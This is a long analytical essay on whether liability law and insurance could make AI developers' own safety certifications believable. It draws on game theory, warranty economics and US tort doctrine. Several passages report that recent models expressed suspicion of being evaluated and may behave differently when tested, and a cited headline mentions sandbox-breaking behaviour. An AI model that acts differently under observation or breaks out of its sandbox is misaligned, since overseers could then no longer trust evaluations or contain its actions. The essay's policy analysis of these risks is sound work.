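# Can liability and insurance make AI developers' own safety certifications credible?

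## How AI developers certify their own systems, and what liability and insurance are

A self-certification is an AI developer's published judgment that its system is safe enough for a given use, or for a given degree of freedom to act without human approval. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, make these judgments when they release a new model. In the United States, they don't need a federal regulator to agree first. A developer earns revenue from a system it judges safe, so outsiders have an obvious reason to discount its judgment.

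One proposed remedy is to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, or find an insurer willing to pay. A false safety assurance would then cost a developer money, so its assurances might deserve more trust. That depends on what developers now publish and on how liability and insurance work.

### What a developer publishes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. With each release, it publishes a system card, a long document of test results and conclusions. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". It also concludes that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's own research.

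Anthropic itself wrote the thresholds behind these ratings, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its staff test several versions of a model during training, then judge the release candidate on its own results and on the trend across earlier versions. They use automated tests, trials of how much the model helps a person with a dangerous task, and probing by outside experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released three weeks before Opus 5.5, describes this procedure and states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside evaluators contribute to the risk ratings and the launch decision, but Anthropic makes both.

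Developers need a good deal of judgment to reach a verdict from test results. The upper of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and an outside firm, Frontier Design Group, paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the two teams that included plant-disease specialists from the three that did not, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Other results suggested the model was less capable. Experts who tried to plan attacks with its help found order-of-magnitude errors and dose figures that were guesses, and none has yet scored a model at the level of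 a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

That verdict may well be right. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts the same verdict on the next model in the line, but he complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher score would have changed it.

The misalignment rating is based more on an argument than on any score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases the argument on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at concealing their actions, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that its staff have thought of the relevant threats. Each later system card states which of these claims the new model weakens. The rating can change against the company's interest. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised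 the risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Even a sincere developer can be wrong about its models' safety, because models may behave differently when tested. Anthropic again rated the risk as low when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. But the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict.

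### What a favourable answer is worth

Customers receive the safety findings and the sales case together. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model had the best scores of any model on the company's own behavioural audit. A few lines away, the page reports that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 and that one tester used it to move 680,000 lines of code in under a day.

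Smaller judgments also have commercial value. Fable 5.2 is on general sale because automatic filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and Anthropic passes the blocked requests to older models. In early testing, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version, and it maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. Customers get a more useful product whether or not that is true. They pay $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent in and $40 per million that the model writes, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public.

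A dispute over research speed shows how much a company's published verdict can differ from its evidence. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research could bring dangerous systems before anyone has learned to control them. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, according to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

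Readers know of the private version because Anthropic showed it to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced in an update to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold (quoted by thezvi). The two statements are technically compatible, since the policy applies to acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and the prospectus relied on what Anthropic expected of future models. But an investor who had read only the system card would have come away with a different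 impression.

METR's involvement is a real improvement on a company's word alone, but Anthropic set its limits. The company invited METR in and kept the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have shown other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

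### The White House accord

Self-policing is also federal policy. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments to what the signatories call four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company undertakes:

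1. to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not break into technical systems;
2. to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
3. to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
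4. to put an independent committee of its board of directors in charge of overseeing the whole, with reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The president himself called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

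The commitment to an outside auditor is the most substantial of the four, but the accord leaves most of the details open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories agreed on no common auditor or testing method, and will meet to work out standards among themselves. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and a company could keep every promise in the accord without the public learning anything more than it knows now.

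Although the federal government has not legislated on independent AI audits, California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills that create a framework for them and a state register of auditors, with standards for the auditors' independence. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the bills, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

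Audits improve the information behind a safety judgment, but they do not by themselves make a developer pay if the judgment turns out to be wrong. Tort law does that, and insurance does so indirectly.

### Liability and insurance, by the example of a factory

Suppose a woman owns a paint factory beside a row of houses. The factory burns, and the fire does $8 million of damage to the houses.

**Tort liability** is the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed. The neighbours can enforce it themselves by suing her, without waiting for a regulator. How much they can recover depends on the rule the court applies. Under **negligence**, she owes them money only if she failed to take reasonable care. If she stored her solvents properly and kept the alarms in order, the neighbours bear the loss. Under **strict liability**, she owes the $8 million however careful she was. Under either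 rule, the neighbours must show that the fire came from her factory. The source of harm is easy to show for a fire but can be very hard to show for other kinds of harm.

She can pass part of this risk to an insurer. The insurer assesses the plant, a process called underwriting, and then sets a yearly price, the **premium**. The **deductible** is the part of a loss that she pays before the insurer pays anything, and the **policy limit** is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose the deductible is $100,000, the limit is $5 million on top of that, and the court holds her liable for the full $8 million. She pays the first $100,000, the insurer pays $5 million, and she pays the remaining $2.9 million. An **exclusion** is a kind of loss the policy does not cover. If her policy excludes solvent explosions and one started the fire, she pays the full $8 million.

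Insurers also buy insurance, called **reinsurance**. Her insurer might pay a reinsurer to cover everything above the first $1 million of any claim. The reinsurer would then bear $4 million of the $5 million, and the neighbours would notice no difference. But if reinsurers refuse to cover a type of risk, ordinary insurers usually offer less cover for it.

**Moral hazard** is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose the owner is strictly liable, and a sprinkler system would cost her $50,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such a fire from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the sprinklers save her 1% of $8 million, or $80,000 a year on average, so she buys them. With the policy above, a fire costs her only $3 million (the deductible plus the part over the limit). The sprinklers then save her only $30,000 a year on average, which is less than they cost, so she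 doesn't buy them.

The insurer, however, would gain $50,000 a year from the sprinklers, which is 1% of its $5 million. It could offer her $30,000 off the premium if she installs them. She would then be $60,000 better off after spending $50,000, so she would install them. This works only if the insurer knows that sprinklers reduce fires, and roughly by how much, and can check that hers are switched on.

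### The question

Suppose the owner puts up a notice saying the plant is safe. Who would pay the neighbours after a fire is a separate question from whether they should believe the notice. If a public fund paid for every burnt house out of taxes, the notice would be no more credible than before, because a careless owner would lose nothing by putting it up. A heavy fine paid to the state wouldn't compensate the neighbours, but it would give a careless owner a reason to take the notice down.

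Anthropic has published a risk rating of "low", and much of the evidence behind it is confidential. Would the prospect of paying damages, or an insurer's terms for covering them, make a developer less likely to publish that rating when its own evidence contradicted it? And would the effect be large enough, and visible enough from outside, to give people who can't see the evidence grounds to believe the rating? Most writing on liability is about the payment of damages rather than these questions.

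## When a financial stake makes a safety claim believable

The argument that a developer's safety rating deserves more trust if the developer must pay for harm has five premises:

1. A false certification leads to a loss for the developer.
2. The loss is in proportion to the harm.
3. The developer can pay it.
4. The people who decide on the release feel it.
5. Those people know the risk well enough for the incentive to affect whether the certification is true.

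Developers are sued for causing harm rather than for making false safety claims, so even the first premise holds only on average. A developer that releases a system as safe when it has a one-in-five chance of causing disaster pays nothing four times out of five. Its incentive to be honest comes from the expected payment, which is the amount it would owe multiplied by the probability of owing it.

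### Claims that cost nothing to make

If a developer has no financial stake in whether its safety rating is accurate, the rating is close to what game theorists call cheap talk. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines this as plain conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". The speaker faces no greater penalty for a false statement than for a true one.

Cheap talk can still be informative. A passenger who tells a taxi driver her address has no reason to lie, because both of them want her to get there. But a poker player learns nothing from what an opponent says about his own hand. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk state that, in general, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed reveals nothing.

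Developers' interests partly align with the public's. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission* and showed that a biased speaker can credibly report only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a system's safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants to grant it a matching amount of freedom. The developer always wants 10 points more. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the developer would add 10 to each one, so exact figures aren't credible.

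The developer can credibly report only whether its system is below or above 30. The regulator then grants the middle of the reported range, either 15 or 65. A developer whose system is exactly at 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both. One with a system above 30 prefers 65 and one with a system below 30 prefers 15, so neither gains by lying. If the developer's bias were 25 points or more, the regulator would learn nothing even from this crude report.

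AI developers are probably not very biased about some harms, such as a coding agent breaking its users' software, because customers abandon a product that does this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that such market forces already discourage harm to customers, but do much less to prevent rare disasters that fall on people who never bought the product. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI.) A developer's unsupported safety claims are therefore least credible for catastrophic risks, which the most important ratings cover.

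In 2023, the White House relied on voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including one to ensure that their products were safe before public release, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The commitments did not require a company that broke them to pay anything.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, and proof, where she can keep quiet but can't lie. If a false safety rating costs a developer money on average, the rating falls between the two, and the higher that average cost, the closer the rating is to proof.

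### Warranties as evidence of quality

Sellers of ordinary goods have the same difficulty. A buyer can't tell a good generator from a bad one in the shop, and every seller will call his generator reliable. In 1977 the economist Michael Spence argued that warranties can help buyers tell good products from bad ones, because a promise to pay for breakdowns costs a seller more if his machines break down more often.

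Suppose a generator that never fails is worth $2,000 to a buyer, and a breakdown costs him $1,000. Good generators break down 2% of the time and bad ones 20%. A seller who covers the full $1,000 can charge $2,000 whatever the buyer thinks of the machine, since the buyer is fully repaid if it breaks down. A seller of good generators expects to pay out $20 per machine and keeps $1,980. A seller of bad ones expects to pay out $200 and keeps $1,800.

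Now suppose the bad seller covers only half the loss and claims that his machine is good. A buyer who believes him expects to bear 2% of $500, or $10, and pays $1,990. The seller expects to pay out 20% of $500, or $100, and keeps $1,890, which is $90 more than before. A good seller who made the same offer would still keep $1,980, or slightly less if the buyer dislikes risk. Only the bad seller gains from the half warranty, so a sensible buyer treats it as a bad sign.

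Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved a general version of this. If buyers reason correctly, even a monopolist selling a product they have never tried will offer a full warranty, because buyers would take anything less as an attempt to mislead them. Spence's version requires a market with many sellers, and buyers who already know how warranties tend to vary with quality. Grossman's version fits frontier AI better, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which buyers could learn that pattern.

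Grossman also considered facts that a seller can prove. If a seller who can't lie says that a closed box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said seven. This reasoning assumes that disclosing good news does the seller no harm. A company that fears helping its competitors has a reason to keep good news secret as well as bad, so Anthropic's redactions to METR's report don't necessarily mean that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

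Outsiders therefore can't rely on disclosure alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to assess developers' safety claims. A warranty avoids this problem because the buyer only needs to be able to tell afterwards whether the product failed, and doesn't have to inspect it in advance.

AI catastrophes fit this model less well than generators do. Both sides can see when a generator stops, but a hospital whose network is shut down by criminals may never find out whether they used a particular model, or whether they would have managed without it. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, Golding considers the related problem of buyers who never claim on their warranties. If half the buyers in the example never claimed, a full warranty would cost the bad seller $100 instead of $200, and he could profit by offering one.

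Grossman's warranty also goes to the buyer, who will pay more for it. Most of the likely victims of an AI disaster have no contract with the developer and can't pay it more for accepting liability. Tort law gives them a claim, but they had no chance to negotiate its terms.

### The release threshold

A simple calculation shows how much an outsider can infer from a release when the law makes developers pay for harm. Suppose a developer gains G by releasing a system. With probability p the system causes harm of size H. If it does, the courts make the developer pay with probability q, and they can collect either the full harm or everything the developer has within their reach, A, whichever is smaller. The expected bill is p × q × min(H, A). The developer releases if its gain is larger than this bill, which means when

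p < G / (q × min(H, A)).

Society gains B from the release and bears the whole harm, so it would want the release only when p < B / H.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing an AI system would bring a gain of $2 billion for both the developer and society, but could cause $100 billion in harm. The developer has $50 billion in assets that claimants could reach, and a 50% chance of having to pay if the harm occurs. If the probability of harm is p, the developer's expected liability is p × 0.5 × $50 billion, so it releases whenever p is below 8%. For society, the expected gain exceeds the expected harm only when p is below 2%.

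| Size of the harm | Society wants release if the risk is below | Developer releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 8% | 16% |
| $50 billion | 4% | 8% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 8% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 8% |

The developer becomes more careful as the potential harm grows to $50 billion, but never careful enough, because it escapes payment half the time. Beyond $50 billion, it has nothing more to lose (it is judgment-proof for the rest), so the highest probability of harm it will accept stays at 8%. For a $1 trillion harm, that is 40 times the probability society would accept.

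So if this developer certifies its system as safe and releases it, outsiders can conclude that it believes the risk is below 8%, but not that the risk is acceptable. Suppose outsiders initially thought any risk between 0% and 20% was equally likely. Without liability, the developer would release the system whatever the risk, so they would still expect a risk of 10% on average. With liability, they can rule out everything above 8%, and the average falls to 4%. But a 4% chance of a $100 billion harm is an expected loss of $4 billion, twice what society gains from the release.

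If courts always made the developer pay, its threshold would fall from 8% to 4%. If they could also collect $100 billion from it, the threshold would fall to 2%, the same as society's. Courts couldn't get the same result by doubling the damages to make up for the cases they miss, because a developer with $50 billion can't pay $200 billion.

Developers can also be too cautious, because they rarely capture the whole benefit of a new technology. If society gained $10 billion from the release and the developer still gained only $2 billion, society would accept a risk of up to 10%, but the developer would hold back some systems that were worth releasing.

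Legal scholars disagree about how far AI governance should rely on this incentive. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. He was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gives tort law a subsidiary role until regulation arrives. The calculation supports Weil where harms are moderate and victims can prove their case. For a trillion-dollar harm, where the threshold is 8%, liability is a poor substitute for someone with the authority to stop the developer.

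### Stakes that a developer chooses

Liability imposed by law applies to every developer. It discourages the riskiest releases, but it doesn't help outsiders tell the remaining developers apart. A developer that estimates its risk at 0.5% and one that estimates it at 7% both release their systems and call them safe.

A developer could distinguish itself by accepting more liability than the law requires. Suppose it promises to pay for any harm its system causes without contesting fault, which raises the chance that it pays from one half to certainty. If the harm would be $50 billion and the developer puts its probability at p, the promise adds p × $25 billion to its expected liability. If customers and regulators reward the promise with business and permissions worth $500 million, making it is worthwhile only for a developer that believes p is below 2%. Outsiders can then infer that developers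 who make the promise believe their risk is below 2%, and that those who release without it believe their risk is between 2% and 8%.

The sorting works only while the promise is optional. If the law required every developer to offer the same terms, none could release profitably above 4%, which would make the public safer. But outsiders could no longer identify the developers below 2%. Lawmakers could keep some of both benefits by setting a compulsory minimum and letting developers promise more.

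A promise to pay has to be large, affordable and enforceable. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a working paper from a compliance firm, sets out these conditions for companies that sell AI-produced expert work. Suppose a client stands to lose $1 million from a bad report and has a 50% chance of proving the failure. The promised payment must be at least $2 million to cover the loss on average. The company must also be able to afford it, and it can't be so far above the client's loss that a court would treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. If courts allowed up to three times the loss, no enforceable promise would be large enough once the chance of proof fell below one third.

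The chance of proving a harm may well fall as AI improves. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer 2026) argues that as systems get better, a growing share of their remaining errors are common to many models, and that a checker built on the same underlying model will miss them. It cites Goel and colleagues, who found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Bauer writes about professional reports, but the same arithmetic requires larger promises for catastrophes. If victims could prove a $100 billion harm only half the time, the developer would have to promise to pay $200 billion.

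### Developers that misjudge the risk

The threshold applies to the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the true risk is 20% and a founder sincerely believes it is 4%. He releases because 4% is below the 8% threshold, and his certificate is honest but wrong. Stronger liability might happen to stop him if it lowered the threshold to 2%, but he would still release if he believed the risk was 1%.

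Trout gives reasons to expect this sort of error. People tend to overweight very small probabilities or round them down to zero. Optimists may judge the average risk correctly and still think their own is lower. Much of the evidence comes from consumers buying insurance, but Trout cites research that finds the same biases in managers. He adds that older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to handle rare risks better. Frontier AI is a young industry, and even a cautious founder would find the risk hard to estimate because models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

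Liability does give a developer a reason to investigate the risk. Without it, a test that revealed for certain whether a system would cause the disaster would be worth nothing to a purely profit-seeking developer, which would release either way. With the liability in the example, a developer that puts the risk at 4% would gain $920 million on average from the test, because in 4% of cases it would give up the $2 billion from release to avoid an expected $25 billion bill. A founder who puts the risk at 0.1% would gain only $23 million, so the founder who most needs to investigate has the least incentive to.

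Investigating risks can also create evidence for a future plaintiff. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects as a way to govern frontier AI, and stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks.

Competition makes overconfidence worse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies this to AI, crediting van der Merwe and colleagues with the idea that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. These developers move faster than rivals who see the danger more clearly.

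Suppose five developers have built similar systems with a true risk of 10%, which is above the 8% threshold for release. Each independently estimates the risk and has a 20% chance of wrongly putting it below 8%. The chance that at least one releases is 67%, compared with 20% if there were only one developer. Stricter liability makes a release less likely but doesn't rule it out. If it lowered the threshold to 2%, and each developer had a 5% chance of so low an estimate, the chance of at least one release would still be about 23%.

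Trout points out that even developers who cared only about the public good would make more mistaken releases as their number grew, if each acted alone on imperfect information. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is for developers to compare risk estimates before anyone releases a system, but liability doesn't make them do so. Outsiders can make a rough correction themselves. If one developer certifies a system while four others hold back similar ones, outsiders can count the others' caution as evidence against the certificate. An insurer could also help by basing its price on its own estimate of the risk instead of the developer's.

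### Executives' pay and the cost of delay

Even if a company knows the risk and can pay for the harm, the people who make its decisions may not share its losses. Suppose an executive receives a $5 million bonus if a system launches this year. She also holds $40 million in company shares, which would become worthless if the company had to pay for a disaster. But there is a 50% chance that she will sell them before a disaster happens and, as before, only a 50% chance that the courts make the company pay. If the probability of a disaster is p, her expected loss is p × $10 million. She therefore gains from the launch at any risk below 50%, although the company's threshold is 8%.

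These figures are invented, but the problem is familiar from other industries. Trout cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resisted spending on safety when it conflicted with profits. He also quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on how hard it is to hold managers accountable for very rare accidents when they stay in their jobs for only a few years. Liability can help indirectly, because shareholders who would bear the loss have a reason to defer executives' bonuses or to recover them after a disaster. Whether they do so depends on the board, so an outsider deciding how much to trust a certificate should look at the executives' pay contracts as well as the company's balance sheet.

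Founders, by contrast, often keep much of their wealth in the company for years, so they would feel the loss, but it might not change their decision. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. His reason is that the industry's leaders appear to believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will shape the future of humanity. A founder who believes that, and who trusts himself more than his rivals, could consider a $50 billion bill worth risking.

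A race also changes the calculation for a founder who cares only about money. The formula assumes that a developer neither gains nor loses by holding back. But if a delay would let a rival take its customers, avoiding that loss is part of the gain from release. If delay would cost the developer $10 billion, its gain from releasing rises from $2 billion to $12 billion, and its threshold rises from 8% to 48%. If delay would cost $23 billion or more, it releases at any level of risk. Society's threshold stays close to 2%, because most of what the developer loses goes to the rival.

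Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric with a similar result. A firm that mainly fears bankruptcy from lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor business takes less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, since they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. He cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after release, as evidence that the race leads firms to neglect catastrophic risks. Those reports fit his account, but they would also fit companies that simply thought the risks were small.

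In a race, a voluntary stake is harder to offer, because a developer that accepts extra liability alone bears a cost its rivals avoid. Imposing liability on every developer reduces the pressure to race. If a developer knows that its rivals would also owe large damages for a disaster, it has less reason to fear that they will release a dangerous system first, and it loses less by waiting. This works only for rivals that the courts can reach and that have something to lose. A competitor abroad, or a start-up with few assets, can still release, and the fear of being overtaken by it can raise the level of risk a well-funded developer will accept.

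## What AI developers can be sued for

The calculations so far used a 50% chance that a developer whose system causes a disaster will have to pay for it. In the United States, the actual chance depends mainly on ordinary tort law because, as Ramakrishnan notes, little regulation applies before a developer releases a model. No AI system has yet caused a disaster for an American court to rule on, so lawyers must reason from older cases about other products and from the first suits over smaller AI harms.

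### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to write software that shuts down a hospital's network, and a patient dies because the staff can't read her records. Her family sues the developer for negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain the law that would apply in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for readers without legal training. As in any negligence case, the family must prove four things:

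1. The developer owed the patient a duty of care. People usually owe one to anyone they put at risk of physical injury, but courts are slower to find a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime.
2. The developer breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, for example by leaving out filters that its competitors use.
3. The breach caused the death. The claim fails if the gang would have got the same help from another model, or if the court thinks the connection is too remote.
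4. The family suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate. A death qualifies, but a lost sale often doesn't.

A strong case can fail at any of these points. If the family had an 80% chance of proving each one, and the four were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of winning.

Developers can't be sued simply because their safety ratings were inaccurate. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing even if it rated its model safe and was badly wrong, while one that didn't take reasonable care may have to pay even if it warned of the danger.

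### Obstacles in AI cases

The gang's crime is the biggest obstacle to the family's claim. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the alleged makers of the fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The court considered the bombers' crime the legal cause of the deaths. OpenAI has taken a similar position over a shooting in Florida in April 2025. According to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*, the company denies responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal.

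A company can be liable for harm from someone else's crime if it should have guarded against that crime, as a landlord can be for ignoring a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries. Developers' own publications could help claimants show that a crime was foreseeable. Anthropic has published its conclusion that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, so it would struggle to argue that such a use was unforeseeable. Edelson (2026), the law firm representing the plaintiffs in seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, claims that OpenAI actually knew about the attack eight months in advance and chose not to tell the police.

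Negligence claims for purely financial losses are also hard to win. Suppose a faulty AI agent disables a payment network for a day, and shops lose $500 million in sales, but nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. Most American courts would reject the shops' negligence claims, for fear that one mistake could make a company liable to an unlimited number of people. Much of the harm from a large cyberattack would be purely financial.

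Contracts can also shift liability from developers to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under such terms, a customer who trusted the developer's safety claims bears the loss if those claims are false. Third parties can still sue because they never agreed to the contract. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would let developers and customers divide liability by contract but would preserve third parties' claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would void business contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to others.

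A claimant also has to find out what happened. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who is liable after an accident. Courts can order a developer to hand over internal documents, but usually only after the claimant has alleged enough facts for the case to go ahead. In the hospital example, the family may not know which model the gang used.

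Claimants may be able to avoid having to prove carelessness by using product liability law, under which the seller of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. But courts developed these rules for physical goods, and have often treated software as a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that an AI system can change after its release, and that it may be hard to divide responsibility among the developers, data suppliers, businesses and users involved. Even if a court treats a model as a product, many states require claimants who allege a bad design to show that a safer one was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care.

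Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, now looks like a smaller obstacle to suing AI developers. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports a general view that the law does not cover generative AI, because the company's own model produces at least part of the content. Courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, according to Creative Collaboration's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Software has no general immunity either, since tort law applies unless a statute provides otherwise, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out.

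### Why negligence rewards following the industry

Under negligence law, how courts interpret "reasonable care" largely determines what a developer does. Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable. In 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Still, usual practice is often the best evidence a jury has, especially in a technical field where most of the experts work for the defendants or their competitors.

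Suppose a developer is considering two precautions. Filters, which every competitor uses, cost $10 million and reduce expected harm by $40 million. Human review of its agents' riskiest actions, which no competitor uses, costs $30 million and reduces expected harm by a further $60 million. Each reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so it buys both.

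Under negligence, the developer certainly buys the filters, because a claimant could easily criticise their absence in court. But it pays for leaving out the review only if a claimant thinks of the review, proves that it would have prevented the harm, and persuades the court that a reasonable company would have used it. If there is a one-in-three chance of all three happening, the review saves the developer only $20 million, which is less than the review costs.

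This affects how much outsiders can learn from a certificate. In the earlier example, a developer with a 50% chance of having to pay would release if the risk were below 8%. If following industry practice cut that chance to 5%, it would release if the risk were below 80%. Outsiders could then infer that the developer had probably taken the usual precautions, but they would learn almost nothing about whether those precautions were enough.

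In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that current American law requires claimants to prove negligence and rarely lets courts award punitive damages. Strict liability would also make the opacity of AI development less of a problem, since claimants who don't have to prove carelessness need fewer of the developer's internal documents. They would still have to prove causation. Weil and Arnold expect that AI harms can usually be traced to particular systems, which is plausible when a developer's own agents cause the harm but optimistic when a criminal has used a model in secret.

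Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, because a developer receives only part of the benefit of a release. Weil and Arnold reply that excessive litigation is least likely where the event triggering liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks. They consider it more likely in fields such as healthcare, where injuries are common even when everyone follows the rules. By that reasoning, the case for strict liability is stronger for an agent that breaks into a hospital's network than for a chatbot with millions of distressed users, some of whom would come to harm whatever it told them.

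A second objection is that the developer of a general-purpose model, which can help with almost any crime, is the wrong party to punish for its users' misuse. But the developer is often the only party that can build in safeguards, and criminals rarely have the money to compensate their victims. Weil claims that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that strict liability is politically feasible. This objection doesn't depend on either doubt, since someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously could still want liability for misuse to depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

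Judges might also refuse to extend strict liability to software. They already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which few people engage in and which remain very risky even with reasonable care. Chatbots are widely used, and most of what they do is harmless. A supporter of strict liability could answer that the relevant activity is training and releasing frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, defends the classification in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, whose title uses an older legal term for "abnormally dangerous". He concedes that the classification wouldn't calm fears of human extinction, but thinks it suits a world in which models do ordinary office work and occasionally hack infrastructure.

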